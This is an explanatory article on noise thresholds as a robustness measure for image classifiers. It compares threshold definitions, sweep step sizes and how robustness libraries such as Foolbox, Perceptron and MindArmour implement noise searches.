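# Noise thresholds as a measure of image-classifier robustness

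## What is a noise threshold for an image classifier?

The noise threshold of an image is the smallest amount of random noise that changes the label an image classifier gives the image. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". To measure a threshold, a tester notes the classifier's label for a clean image, adds faint random noise and runs the classifier again. If the label stays the same, the tester goes back to the clean image and adds stronger noise. The label usually changes eventually, and the tester records the noise level at which it first does.

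Suppose a classifier reads a handwritten digit as a 7 without noise and at noise levels 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but as a 2 at 0.4. The recorded threshold is 0.4, the lowest tested level at which the label changed, although the label may already change at an untested level between 0.3 and 0.4. The threshold is specific to one image, one classifier and one kind of noise. Two random noise patterns of the same strength can also lead to different labels, so a full definition must specify how often the label has to change, or *flip*, before a level counts. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) does this by setting a minimum flip probability.

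### Images, labels and the decision boundary

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and all noise levels below refer to that scale. A change of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 steps.

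The length of the list is the input dimension, D. MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, has grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so D = 784. Levene and Harris (2026) use these images as lists of 784 values between 0 and 1 in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. The colour photographs in CIFAR-10, another standard collection, are 32 by 32 pixels, so D = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Networks for larger photographs often take a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values in colour. The three networks that Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) tested in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* took crops of this size.

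An image classifier gives each possible label a score and outputs the label with the highest score. The inputs at which the output changes from one label to another form the *decision boundary*. For example, a classifier for two-pixel images might label an image "bright" if the two values add up to more than 1, and "dark" otherwise. Its decision boundary is the line where the values add up to exactly 1. An image with values 0.8 and 0.5 has a sum of 1.3, so it is labeled "bright". Noise that subtracts 0.2 from both pixels lowers the sum to 0.9 and flips the label. Noise that adds 0.2 to one pixel and subtracts 0.2 from the other leaves the sum at 1.3, so the label stays the same even though each value changes by the same amount as before. Whether noise flips the label therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

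### Gaussian, salt-and-pepper and uniform noise

Three families of noise are common, and each has a noise level, a single number that sets its strength. In the formulas, xᵢ is a clean pixel value, xᵢ′ is the noisy value, and "clip" is a correction explained below.

**Gaussian noise** adds a separate random number to every pixel value:

xᵢ′ = clip(xᵢ + σzᵢ), with zᵢ a random draw from the standard normal distribution.

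The noise level is the standard deviation σ. About two thirds of the pixel values change by less than σ, and about one in twenty change by more than 2σ. The result looks like fine grain over the whole picture. It imitates the electronic noise of a camera's sensor and amplifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) associate it with low light in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Papers do not always report σ directly. For example, Cyranka, Georges and Meyer (2019) set σ to 0.1 times the square root of their noise parameter in *Mapper Based Classifier*.

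**Salt-and-pepper noise** leaves most pixels alone and ruins the rest:

xᵢ′ = 0 with probability p/2, 1 with probability p/2, and xᵢ with probability 1 − p.

The level p is the share of pixels that the noise replaces. The picture looks clean except for scattered black and white specks. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) uses this noise to simulate sensor malfunctions and bit errors in transmission. On an MNIST digit, p = 0.1 replaces about 78 of the 784 pixels. Many of those replacements have no effect, because most of the image is already black and half of the new values are black. For colour images, the tester must also choose whether to replace whole pixels, which gives black and white specks, or the three colour values independently, which gives coloured ones.

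**Uniform noise** is additive like Gaussian noise but has a hard limit:

xᵢ′ = clip(xᵢ + uᵢ), with uᵢ equally likely to fall anywhere between −a and a.

The level of uniform noise is the half-width a, and no value changes by more than a. The result again looks like grain, but without the occasional large outliers of Gaussian noise. Franceschi and colleagues treat uniform noise as a model of quantization, the rounding of a continuous signal to a limited set of values. The rounding error is at most half a step, which is about 0.002 with 256 grey levels and 0.033 with 16.

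*Clipping* deals with values that leave the allowed range. Adding 0.3 to a pixel at 0.9 gives 1.2, which is brighter than white and has no meaning as a pixel. The usual remedy is to cut it back to the nearest allowed value:

clip(v) = max(0, min(1, v)).

Clipping pixel values to the valid range makes the noise weaker than its nominal level, by an amount that depends on the image, as Rauber and Bethge (2020) point out in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.2, only about 1% of draws push a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 out of range, so clipping has little effect. On a black pixel, every negative draw is clipped to 0, and the typical change (the square root of the average squared change) falls from 0.2 to about 0.14. An MNIST digit, which is mostly black, therefore receives much less noise than a grey photograph at the same σ. Rauber and Bethge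 give an exact calculation of how far to scale up a noise pattern so that it has the intended size after clipping. Salt-and-pepper noise needs no clipping because it sets pixels to the ends of the range.

When clipping happens also matters, because many networks expect pixel values that have been shifted and rescaled and no longer range from 0 to 1. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) scale each image to the range 0 to 1, add the noise, clip, round to 8 bits, and then apply the rescaling that the network expects. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 after that last step would put a different amount of noise in the picture.

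### Thresholds and accuracy at a fixed noise level

Most published tests of noise robustness add a fixed level of noise to every image in a test set and report the share of correct answers, not a threshold. Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, ImageNet-C, has five fixed severities for each type of corruption. In a noise experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, uniform noise of width 0.1 cut the accuracy of the network VGG-16 from 89.91% to 44.02%, while human observers' accuracy fell only from 80.50% to 75.13%.

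Accuracy at a given noise level measures how many images a classifier still labels correctly, while a noise threshold measures how much noise can be added to a particular image before the classifier mislabels it. Thresholds often cannot be calculated from accuracy data. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, never showed a network the same image twice within an experiment, so they tested each image at only one noise level.

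Accuracy at a given noise level is easy to calculate from the thresholds of individual images. Suppose a classifier labels five images correctly without noise, and their Gaussian thresholds are 0.05 (frog), 0.12 (ship), 0.20 (horse), 0.31 (truck) and 0.60 (plane). If a label that has flipped stays flipped at every higher noise level, the accuracy at level σ is the share of images whose threshold is above σ.

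| Noise level σ | Images still labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | frog, ship, horse, truck, plane | 100% |
| 0.05 | ship, horse, truck, plane | 80% |
| 0.12 | horse, truck, plane | 60% |
| 0.20 | truck, plane | 40% |
| 0.31 | plane | 20% |
| 0.60 | none | 0% |

Accuracy is constant between these levels, so the five thresholds determine the whole curve. Under this rule, the area under the curve always equals the mean of the thresholds, which is 0.256 here.

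A second invented classifier has thresholds of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.24 on the same images. It gets all five right at σ = 0.10, compared with 80% for the first classifier, but none right at σ = 0.25, compared with 40% for the first. Which classifier does better depends on the noise level, so the whole curve is more informative than a test at one level.

This happens with real models. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) apply the same counting rule to deliberately chosen perturbations and object to ranking models at a single perturbation size. When they measured size as Euclidean length and changed it from the value a public leaderboard uses, 17 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking.

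Two conditions apply to the table. The first is that the classifier labels the original image correctly. A threshold marks a change of label, and if the original label was wrong, the change may correct it. Cyranka and colleagues avoid this problem by adding noise only to images that their classifiers label correctly, and they report accuracy as a share of those images.

The second condition, that no label flips back, can fail with random noise. If the horse flips at 0.20 but returns to "horse" at 0.30, three of the five images are classified correctly in a direct test at 0.30, but only two would be expected from the thresholds. Scionis and colleagues avoid this problem by counting an image as lost at a given size if any perturbation up to that size changes its label, so an image lost at one size is also lost at all larger ones.

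### Smallest perturbations and the origin of the measure

The idea of scoring a classifier by the smallest change that makes it fail comes from research on *adversarial perturbations*, which are changes designed to cause such failures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They found such changes, often too faint for a person to notice, for every network they studied, and reported their average size.

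Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) turned this into a general yardstick in *Foolbox*, a software library for testing classifiers. Their definition, which they credit to Szegedy and colleagues, is

R = average over images x of ρ(x),

where ρ(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer on x. They divide pixel differences by the width of the allowed range, so that a model working on values from 0 to 255 and one working on values from 0 to 1 get comparable scores. Nobody can compute ρ(x) exactly for a realistic network. The library therefore runs many search methods, and the user keeps the smallest successful perturbation that any of them finds.

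Those methods included Gaussian, uniform and salt-and-pepper noise, and each searched for the weakest noise that caused a misclassification. The documentation of an earlier Foolbox version describes the Gaussian method as "gradually increasing the standard deviation until the input is misclassified". The standard deviation at which this happens is the noise threshold. In the current version of Foolbox, the salt-and-pepper method still increases the noise until the classifier fails, but the Gaussian and additive uniform methods use a noise size that the user sets in advance.

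Random noise is a poor way to find the smallest perturbation. Rauber and Bethge call it a "naive" attack because the noise pattern doesn't depend on the image. An adversarial perturbation comes from a search that uses the image and the classifier's responses to it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such perturbations as small but "intentionally worst-case".

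The image in the two-pixel example has a sum of 1.3, so someone who knows the classifier's rule can reach the boundary by subtracting 0.15 from each pixel. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.15, with equal chance, reaches the boundary only when both pixels go down, which happens one time in four. In an image with hundreds of pixels, the increases and decreases largely cancel, so random noise has to be much stronger than a deliberate change to reach the boundary.

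Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with Gaussian noise on MNIST. For one small network, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel brought accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network, and σ = 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. Even at σ = 1, when a person could hardly read the digits, accuracy in their demonstration was still 51%. A classifier can thus have a high noise threshold and still be fooled by a tiny adversarial perturbation. A classifier with a low noise threshold, however, must also be vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations, because any noise pattern that flips a label is itself a perturbation that works, and the smallest one can be no larger.

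Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish the two quantities as average-case and worst-case performance. Which one matters depends on the risk being considered. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) argues that the average case is often more relevant in practice, since Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise occur naturally in many applications. That argument is strongest for cases like a camera in poor light, where nobody chooses the noise, and it does not hold where someone has a motive to fool the classifier.

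## How is the threshold defined when every draw of noise differs?

A noise level fixes the strength of the noise but not its pattern, so the smallest level that flips the label varies from draw to draw. For example, the two-pixel image with values 0.8 and 0.5 is "bright" because its pixels sum to more than 1. At σ = 0.2, about one draw of Gaussian noise in seven flips its label to "dark".

A usable definition of the threshold has to state how many draws the tester takes at each noise level and how many of them must flip the label. The threshold can't be the lowest level at which a flip is possible, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit and an extreme draw can flip the label at any level above zero. At σ = 0.05, about one draw in 90,000 does so. It also can't be the level at which every draw flips the label, because some draws at any level make the image brighter.

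### Four definitions

The simplest rule is to draw new noise once at each level and stop when the classifier first gets the image wrong. Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.additive_noise* (2019), part of a library for testing robustness, does this over up to 10,000 levels by default. A second run on the same image will usually stop at a different level. The recorded levels need converting because the code multiplies the noise by the level twice. For pixel values from 0 to 1, a recorded Gaussian level of e corresponds to σ = e²/√3, so a result of 0.5 means σ was about 0.14.

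A tester can remove the randomness within a sweep by drawing one noise pattern and scaling it up. The noisy image is x + tz, where the pattern z stays fixed and only the scale t grows. Repeating the sweep with the same z gives the same threshold, but a different z usually gives a different one. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) define robustness to random noise this way in *Robustness of classifiers*. They draw a random direction z of length 1 and find the scale, positive or negative, with the smallest absolute value that changes the label. A negative scale subtracts the pattern, so a pattern that moves the image away from a boundary when added can move it towards that boundary when subtracted.

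A variant fades the image into a fixed picture of pure noise. In Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.blended_noise* (2019), the noisy image is (1 − w) times the original plus w times the noise picture, and w rises from 0 to 1. The code first draws up to 1,000 noise pictures until it finds one that the classifier labels differently from the original image. This ensures that the label changes by w = 1, but it also means that the thresholds describe selected noise pictures, which may not be typical. Foolbox includes a similar search.

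Another rule takes N draws at each level and counts the level if at least one of them flips the label. Foolbox applies this test in its repeated-noise methods, with 100 draws by default. The result depends heavily on N. If the flip probability at some level is P, the chance of at least one flip is

1 − (1 − P)ᴺ.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows a CIFAR-10 image that a network labelled "frog" in 0.21% of draws at σ = 0.04. A batch of 100 draws has about a 19% chance of containing at least one "frog" label, and a batch of 1,000 has an 88% chance. A tester who takes more draws will therefore tend to report a lower threshold for the same classifier.

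The remaining definition sets a required flip share q and counts a level once the flip probability reaches it. Franceschi and colleagues state it formally. With q in place of their symbol ε, the threshold of an image x is

r_q(x) = min { |α| : P[g(x + αv) ≠ g(x)] ≥ q }.

Here g(x) is the label that the classifier gives x, v is a random noise pattern from a fixed distribution, and α is the factor that scales the pattern. P is the probability over all possible draws of v. If no scale reaches the required share, the threshold is infinite. Franceschi and colleagues chose a q of 1.5% in most of their experiments and 15% in one.

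They fix the Gaussian pattern v so that its variances add up to 1 across all D values of the image. This gives α = σ√D when every pixel value gets the same noise level σ. A threshold of α = 1 therefore means σ = 0.036 on an MNIST digit, where √D = 28, and σ = 0.018 on a CIFAR-10 photograph. For uniform noise on every pixel value, α is the half-width a.

Of the four definitions, only the required flip share gives a threshold that does not depend on which draws the tester got. The tester uses the draws to estimate that threshold, and small values of q require many draws. At a noise level where the true flip probability is 1.5%, a batch of 100 draws contains 1.5 flips on average, and 22% of such batches contain none. With 10,000 draws, the typical error of the estimated share is about 0.12 percentage points.

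### The definitions on a linear classifier

All four thresholds can be calculated exactly for a linear classifier with two labels. The numbers below were calculated for this idealised case, without clipping, rather than measured on a real network.

The classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and its label depends on whether the score is positive. Its decision boundary is flat, and the distance from the image to it is δ = |f(x)|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights. Gaussian noise changes the score by σ(w·z). This is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, so it is itself normal, with standard deviation σ‖w‖. Dividing by ‖w‖ turns the change in score into a distance. The noise moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a normal amount with standard deviation σ, and its movement in all other directions has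 no effect on the label. The label flips when the movement towards the boundary exceeds δ, which has probability

P(flip) = Φ(−δ/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t.

Setting this equal to q and solving for σ gives the threshold

σ_q = δ / (−Φ⁻¹(q)), for q below 50%.

Ford and colleagues use the same relation in reverse, starting with an error rate and calculating a distance. In their example, a linear model that makes errors on 1% of draws at σ = 0.1 has an error at a distance of about 0.23 from the clean image. The input dimension does not appear in the formula.

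The two-pixel image lies 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.212 from its boundary. The last column of the table gives its thresholds in pixel units.

| Rule | Threshold in units of δ | σ for the two-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| One new draw per level, in steps of 0.1δ | varies between runs, median 1.1 | median 0.23 |
| One fixed pattern, positive scales only | varies between patterns, infinite for half of them | a quarter flip by 0.31 |
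| Any flip among 100 draws | even chance of a flip at 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Flip share q = 1.5% | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Flip share q = 10% | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Flip share q = 25% | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Flip share q = 50% | none | none |

For the same image and classifier, the rules that give a definite threshold produce values that differ by a factor of more than three, so a published threshold means little unless readers know which rule was used.

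With one draw per level and steps of 0.1δ, about five runs in six stop between 0.7δ and 1.7δ. Finer steps would change these figures, since they give the noise more chances to flip the label early. With N draws per level, the noise level at which there is an even chance that at least one draw flips the label is 0.67δ for 10 draws, 0.41δ for 100 and 0.31δ for 1,000. It keeps falling towards zero as N grows, because Gaussian noise at any level has some chance of flipping the label.

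A fixed pattern has a component s in the direction of the boundary, and the label flips at the scale t = δ/s. Half of all patterns have a negative s, so they push the image away from the boundary and never flip the label at any scale. Among the other half, patterns almost parallel to the boundary have a tiny s and a very large threshold. These are common enough that the average threshold is infinite even after the tester discards the patterns that never flip the label. A median or another percentile still works if the tester computes it only over the patterns that flip the label.

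The share of fixed patterns that have flipped the label by scale t is Φ(−δ/t), the same formula as the flip probability. The threshold for q = 10% is therefore also the scale by which 10% of fixed patterns have flipped the label. If the tester also allows negative scales, as Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard do, the share doubles. Practically every pattern then flips the label at a large enough scale, and half do so by a scale of magnitude 1.48δ.

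No noise level reaches a flip share of 50%, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. For every draw that moves the image towards the boundary, an equally likely draw moves it the same distance away. The flip probability is 40% at 3.9δ and 49% at about 40δ, and it keeps approaching 50% as the noise grows. A classifier with more than two labels can exceed 50%, since the image may then have boundaries on several sides.

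The linear formula also gives a guarantee for some nonlinear classifiers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) studies classifiers that output the most likely label under Gaussian noise. For two labels, if the flip probability P at noise level σ is below 50%, no change to the image shorter than −σΦ⁻¹(P) can alter the most likely label. This length equals δ when the underlying classifier is linear. The linear case is the worst one, so the flip probability alone cannot guarantee a larger length.

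### Flips and errors

The formula of Franceschi and colleagues compares the label of the noisy image with the classifier's own label for the clean image. Other tests compare it with the true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, separate three conditions that different papers had used for a successful perturbation:

- prediction change: the classifier's label for the noisy image differs from its label for the clean image;
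- corrupted instance: the classifier's label for the noisy image differs from the true label of the clean image;
- error region: the classifier's label for the noisy image differs from the true label of the noisy image itself.

A flip is a change in the classifier's prediction. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly, a flip is also an error. If it labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the two conditions give different thresholds. Under prediction change, the threshold is the noise needed to change the label from "dog" to anything else. Under the corrupted-instance condition, which requires only that the label be wrong, the threshold is zero because the label is already wrong without noise. Ford and colleagues use the corrupted-instance condition. For each test image, they measure the σ at which 1% of draws cause an error, and they assign σ = 0 to every image that the network misclassifies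 without noise.

Counting label flips instead of errors can change the mean threshold considerably. Suppose a classifier labels four images correctly, with thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and labels a fifth wrongly, with that label flipping at 0.5. The mean threshold is 0.30 if the tester counts flips and 0.20 if the tester counts errors. Leaving out the fifth image gives 0.25. Counting flips never gives the lower mean, because the two thresholds are equal for correctly labelled images and the error threshold is zero for the rest.

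If a classifier gives every image the same label, that label never flips, so all its thresholds based on flips are infinite. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, point out that such a classifier is perfectly robust to perturbations but inaccurate. Under the corrupted-instance condition, its thresholds are infinite for images that belong to its one class and zero for all others. Anyone who reports thresholds based on flips should therefore also report the accuracy on clean images.

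The error-region condition is hard to apply because someone has to decide what the noisy image shows. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that labels for noisy images usually do not exist and adopts the corrupted-instance condition. According to Diochnos and colleagues, the prediction-change and error-region conditions coincide when the classifier is right about the clean image and the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. They prefer the error-region condition in general because the conditions led to significantly different results for some simple learning problems. Faint noise rarely puts the true label in doubt. But if the noise is so strong that a person cannot read the digit, it is unclear whether a 7 is still a 7, and a changed prediction is weak evidence of a fault in the classifier.

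Testers can also require more than a change in the top label. Rauber and colleagues offer one criterion that counts a perturbation as successful only when the original label drops out of the k highest-scoring labels, and another based on the probability the classifier assigns to the original label. For k above 1, the top-k criterion is stricter than requiring only a change in the top label, so it gives an equal or higher threshold.

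### Flips that do not last

In the linear case, the flip probability rises steadily with σ, so a label that flips back during a sweep does so by chance. At σ = 1.1δ the flip probability is only 18%, so if a draw flips the label there, a new draw at σ = 1.2δ will restore the original label about 80% of the time. The tester can average out this variation by taking more draws at each σ.

In a nonlinear classifier the flip probability itself can fall as the noise rises. Suppose a second label occupies only a strip that begins at distance δ from the image and ends at 2δ, and the original label applies again on the far side. Gaussian noise flips the label only if it lands the image inside the strip, which has probability

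Φ(−δ/σ) − Φ(−2δ/σ).

The flip probability rises and then falls as σ increases, because weak noise rarely reaches the strip and strong noise often overshoots it. The probability is 2.3% at σ = 0.5δ and 13.6% at σ = δ. It peaks at 16.1% near σ = 1.47δ, then falls to 9.3% at 4δ and 3.9% at 10δ.

Very strong noise can also restore a label by obscuring the picture. According to a comment in Baidu's blending code, random noise images "tend to be classified into the same class", so the search may need very many draws if the original image belongs to that class. For example, if a network labels pure noise "carpet", a photograph of a carpet might change to another label under moderate noise and return to "carpet" when the image is almost all noise.

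When more noise can reverse a flip, two similar definitions of the threshold can give different results. Franceschi and colleagues use the smallest noise size at which the flip probability is at least the required share, q. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard had earlier used the largest noise size at which it is at most q. The two definitions give the same threshold if the flip probability rises smoothly and never falls. In the strip example with q = 15%, the first definition gives a threshold of about 1.13δ. The second gives no threshold, because the flip probability drops below 15% again near 2δ and stays below it, so there is no largest noise size. With q = 20%, the first definition gives an infinite threshold, because the flip probability never gets that high.

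A search that stops at the first flip cannot detect any of this. It finds where a range of label-flipping noise levels starts, but not whether that range ends. To find that out, the tester has to continue the sweep and estimate the flip probability at higher levels.

### The breakdown point in statistics

The *breakdown point*, an older measure from statistics, resembles a noise threshold. It is the smallest share of the data that must be replaced, in the worst case, to move an estimate arbitrarily far. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, but replacing the 5 with 5,000 moves it to 1,002. A larger replacement would move it further, so the mean's breakdown point here is 1/5. The median stays at 3 after the same replacement. Moving it without limit takes three bad values, so its breakdown point is 3/5.

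The breakdown point also applies to fitted models. Fitting a line by least squares has a breakdown point of 1/n for n observations, so a single outlier can ruin the fit (*Outlier-robust neural network training*, 2023). *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) proves that a different training method for neural networks withstands contamination of up to 50% of the training data.

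The share p in salt-and-pepper noise looks similar, since it is also a share of values that the tester replaces. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) describe a variant of the breakdown point that is even closer, based on how many observations someone must change to move an estimate by a fixed amount. The median of the five numbers above moves by 1 after one replacement and by 2 after two. A flip is also a finite change, whereas the classical breakdown point concerns estimates that go to infinity, which a label cannot do.

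The analogy fails because a breakdown point describes damage to the data used to produce an estimate or train a model, whereas a noise threshold describes damage to one new image after the classifier has been trained. Even the version of the breakdown point made for classifiers concerns the training data. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021) describes an "angular breakdown point" for linear classifiers, the smallest share of the training sample that someone must replace to turn the decision boundary by at least 90 degrees. A classifier could do well on this measure and still change its label for a particular image when faint noise is added.

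The breakdown point is also a worst-case measure, in which an opponent chooses which values to replace and what to replace them with. Salt-and-pepper noise replaces randomly chosen pixels, so a threshold of p = 0.3 does not mean that the classifier can withstand any replacement of fewer than 30% of an image's pixels. The worst-case counterpart for a single input is the smallest number of values that an opponent must change to make the classifier fail. Diochnos and colleagues calculated limits on this number for inputs made of random bits. For any classifier with a 1% error rate on strings of 10,000 bits, an opponent can raise the error rate to 50% by changing about 117 well-chosen bits (1.2%) per string.

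## How is the noise level raised, and how much does the step size matter?

The usual way to find a threshold is a sweep, which tests noise levels in order from faint to strong. The tester chooses a grid of levels and runs a loop like this one:

```
original = classify(image)
for level in 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, ..., 1.00:
    noise = new random pattern at this level
    noisy = clip(image + noise, 0, 1)
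    if classify(noisy) differs from original:
        return level
return "no flip up to 1.00"
```

Each use of the classifier is a *model call*, and model calls account for nearly all of the computation. The last line covers censored images, whose labels never flip within the tested range.

The size of the step between levels affects only the precision of the recorded threshold if the tester scales up one fixed noise pattern. If the tester draws a new pattern at every level, as in this loop, a smaller step also lowers the threshold.

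### Why a finer grid lowers the result

The linear classifier shows the size of the effect. At noise level σ, a draw flips the label with probability Φ(−δ/σ), where δ is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. A sweep continues past a level only if the draw there fails to flip the label. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the flip probabilities at successive levels, the chance that the sweep gets past the first k levels is

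(1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − P_k).

With steps of 0.1δ, 56% of sweeps get past σ = δ and 46% get past 1.1δ, so the median first flip is at 1.1δ. Steps of 0.01δ put ten times as many draws below any given level. Each of those draws has only a small chance of flipping the label, but there are so many that half of all sweeps have stopped by 0.63δ.

The table gives calculated results for four step sizes, without clipping. The image and the classifier are the same in every row.

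| Step | Median first flip | Middle half of sweeps | Flip probability at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5δ | 2.0δ | 1.5δ to 3.0δ | 31% |
| 0.1δ | 1.1δ | 0.9δ to 1.4δ | 18% |
| 0.01δ | 0.63δ | 0.54δ to 0.73δ | 5.6% |
| 0.001δ | 0.45δ | 0.40δ to 0.49δ | 1.3% |

Repeated sweeps give more similar results as the steps shrink. A tester who repeats a fine sweep may therefore mistake consistency for accuracy, although the result depends mostly on which noise levels are tested.

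Rounding error, by contrast, is never more than one step. Suppose one fixed noise pattern flips the label at a scale of 1.2345δ. A sweep that reuses this pattern records 1.3δ with steps of 0.1δ, 1.24δ with steps of 0.01δ and 1.235δ with steps of 0.001δ. As the steps get smaller, the recorded value converges to the true one. If the sweep draws new noise at each step, the recorded value instead falls slowly towards zero as the steps get smaller.

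Extra draws at each level lower the median, as extra levels do. If the tester keeps steps of 0.1δ but takes ten new draws per level and stops at any flip, the median falls to 0.6δ, close to the result for single draws in steps of 0.01δ.

This also distorts comparisons between images. Suppose one image lies 0.1 from the boundary and another lies 1.0 from it, and a tester sweeps both in steps of σ = 0.01. The step is 0.1δ for the first image, which gives a median recorded threshold of 0.11, and 0.01δ for the second, which gives 0.63. The second image is ten times as far from the boundary, but its median recorded threshold is less than six times as high.

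### Sweeps in published code

Perceptron, the robustness library from Baidu, uses the basic loop for Gaussian and uniform noise, with 10,000 equal steps by default. The steps are equal in the code's setting but not in the noise, whose amplitude grows with the square of the setting:

| Setting | Half-width a of uniform noise | σ of Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.036 |
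| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.144 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.325 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.577 |

Half of the 10,000 levels therefore have a uniform half-width of 0.25 or less, compared with a quarter if the half-widths were equally spaced. The Gaussian sweep ends at σ = 0.577, although the description in the code refers to standard deviations between 0 and 1.

Anyone who converts these settings to noise levels has to convert each one before averaging. If two images flip at settings of 0.2 and 0.8, their uniform half-widths are 0.04 and 0.64, with a mean of 0.34. Squaring the mean setting of 0.5 gives 0.25, which is too low.

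The many faint levels also make early flips more likely. For the two-pixel image, again ignoring clipping, the median noise level at the first flip falls from σ = 0.23 with steps of 0.1δ to about σ = 0.08 with Perceptron's default grid. Only about one draw in 270 flips the label at that level, but the sweep reaches it after about 3,700 draws.

In the earlier version of Foolbox, the Gaussian and uniform methods tried 1,000 noise levels between 0 and 1 by default, according to its documentation page *Decision-based attacks*. The wording is close to Perceptron's, but the two libraries may still scale the noise differently. A tester with old Foolbox results should check the source code of the version used before squaring any settings.

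Perceptron handles salt-and-pepper noise separately. Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.salt_pepper* (2019) limits the number of noise levels to the number of pixels in the image. An MNIST digit gets 784 levels and a CIFAR-10 photograph gets 1,024, while a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gets the full 10,000. The setting, p, is the total share of pixels replaced, and the code turns whole pixels black or white.

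On an MNIST digit, each step raises the expected number of replaced pixels by one, but the actual number varies much more. At p = 0.2 the average is 157 pixels, with a standard deviation of about 11, so about 46% of the time the draw at the next level replaces fewer pixels than the one before. According to a comment in the code, a higher setting usually means a larger perturbation, but "this relationship is not strictly monotonic".

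The routine repeats the sweep up to ten times. By default it returns at the first flip, so a second sweep runs only if the first found none. If the user turns early stopping off, each successful sweep sets the upper limit of the next to 1.2 times the level at which it found a flip. The code also skips any noisy image that is at least as far from the original as the best one so far. The routine is then searching for the smallest perturbation that causes a flip, and more repetitions can only lower the result.

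For the same noise, Foolbox's older documentation lists defaults of 100 levels and ten repetitions, whereas the current version runs 1,000 steps by default. Changes like this are a reason to report the version number, as Rauber and colleagues ask users to do. In their numbering scheme, the second number rises with compatible changes that can affect benchmark results, so two models' results are comparable only if they come from versions whose first two numbers match.

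To find a threshold for Gaussian or additive uniform noise with the current version, a tester has to call a repeated-noise method at each noise size on a grid. With the default of 100 draws per size, testing twenty sizes takes up to 2,000 model calls per image. Some variants keep the noise size fixed after clipping.

These libraries return the noisy image by default, so a tester can measure its noise without relying on the setting. For additive noise, the root-mean-square difference from the clean image is close to the standard deviation of the noise if clipping is rare. For salt-and-pepper noise, the share of changed pixels is a lower limit on p, because a black pixel replaced by black does not count as changed.

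### Searching by halving

A binary search needs far fewer noise levels than a search in equal steps. It tests the middle of a range, then continues in the lower half if the label flips there and in the upper half otherwise. Ten tests narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width, a precision that would take about 1,000 equal steps.

Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.salt_and_pepper_attack* (2019), part of the MindArmour security library, uses this method. The search covers settings from 0 to 0.5, so the first test is at 0.25. Each round has ten tests, with new noise each time. If none of them flips the label, another round starts, up to 100 rounds. The documentation, MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks*, lists this limit as 100 iterations, but each iteration contains ten model calls, so an image whose label never flips uses 1,000 calls.

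In MindArmour, the share p of replaced values is about twice the setting, because the code replaces a value with the dark extreme with a probability equal to the setting, and with the bright extreme with the same probability. A setting of 0.1 replaces about 20% of the values, and the first test, at 0.25, replaces about half. The code also treats the red, green and blue values of a colour image independently, whereas Perceptron turns whole pixels black or white, so the two kinds of noise differ even at the same p.

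The 2019 code has two further faults. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it sets dark noise values to −1 instead of 0, and it then rescales the whole image, including values the noise had not altered. The rescaling, rather than the specks, could therefore flip the prediction. A later revision, *Merge pull request !241 from ZhidanLiu/master*, included in version 1.3.0, uses the ends of the allowed range and drops the rescaling, but still counts dark and bright values separately.

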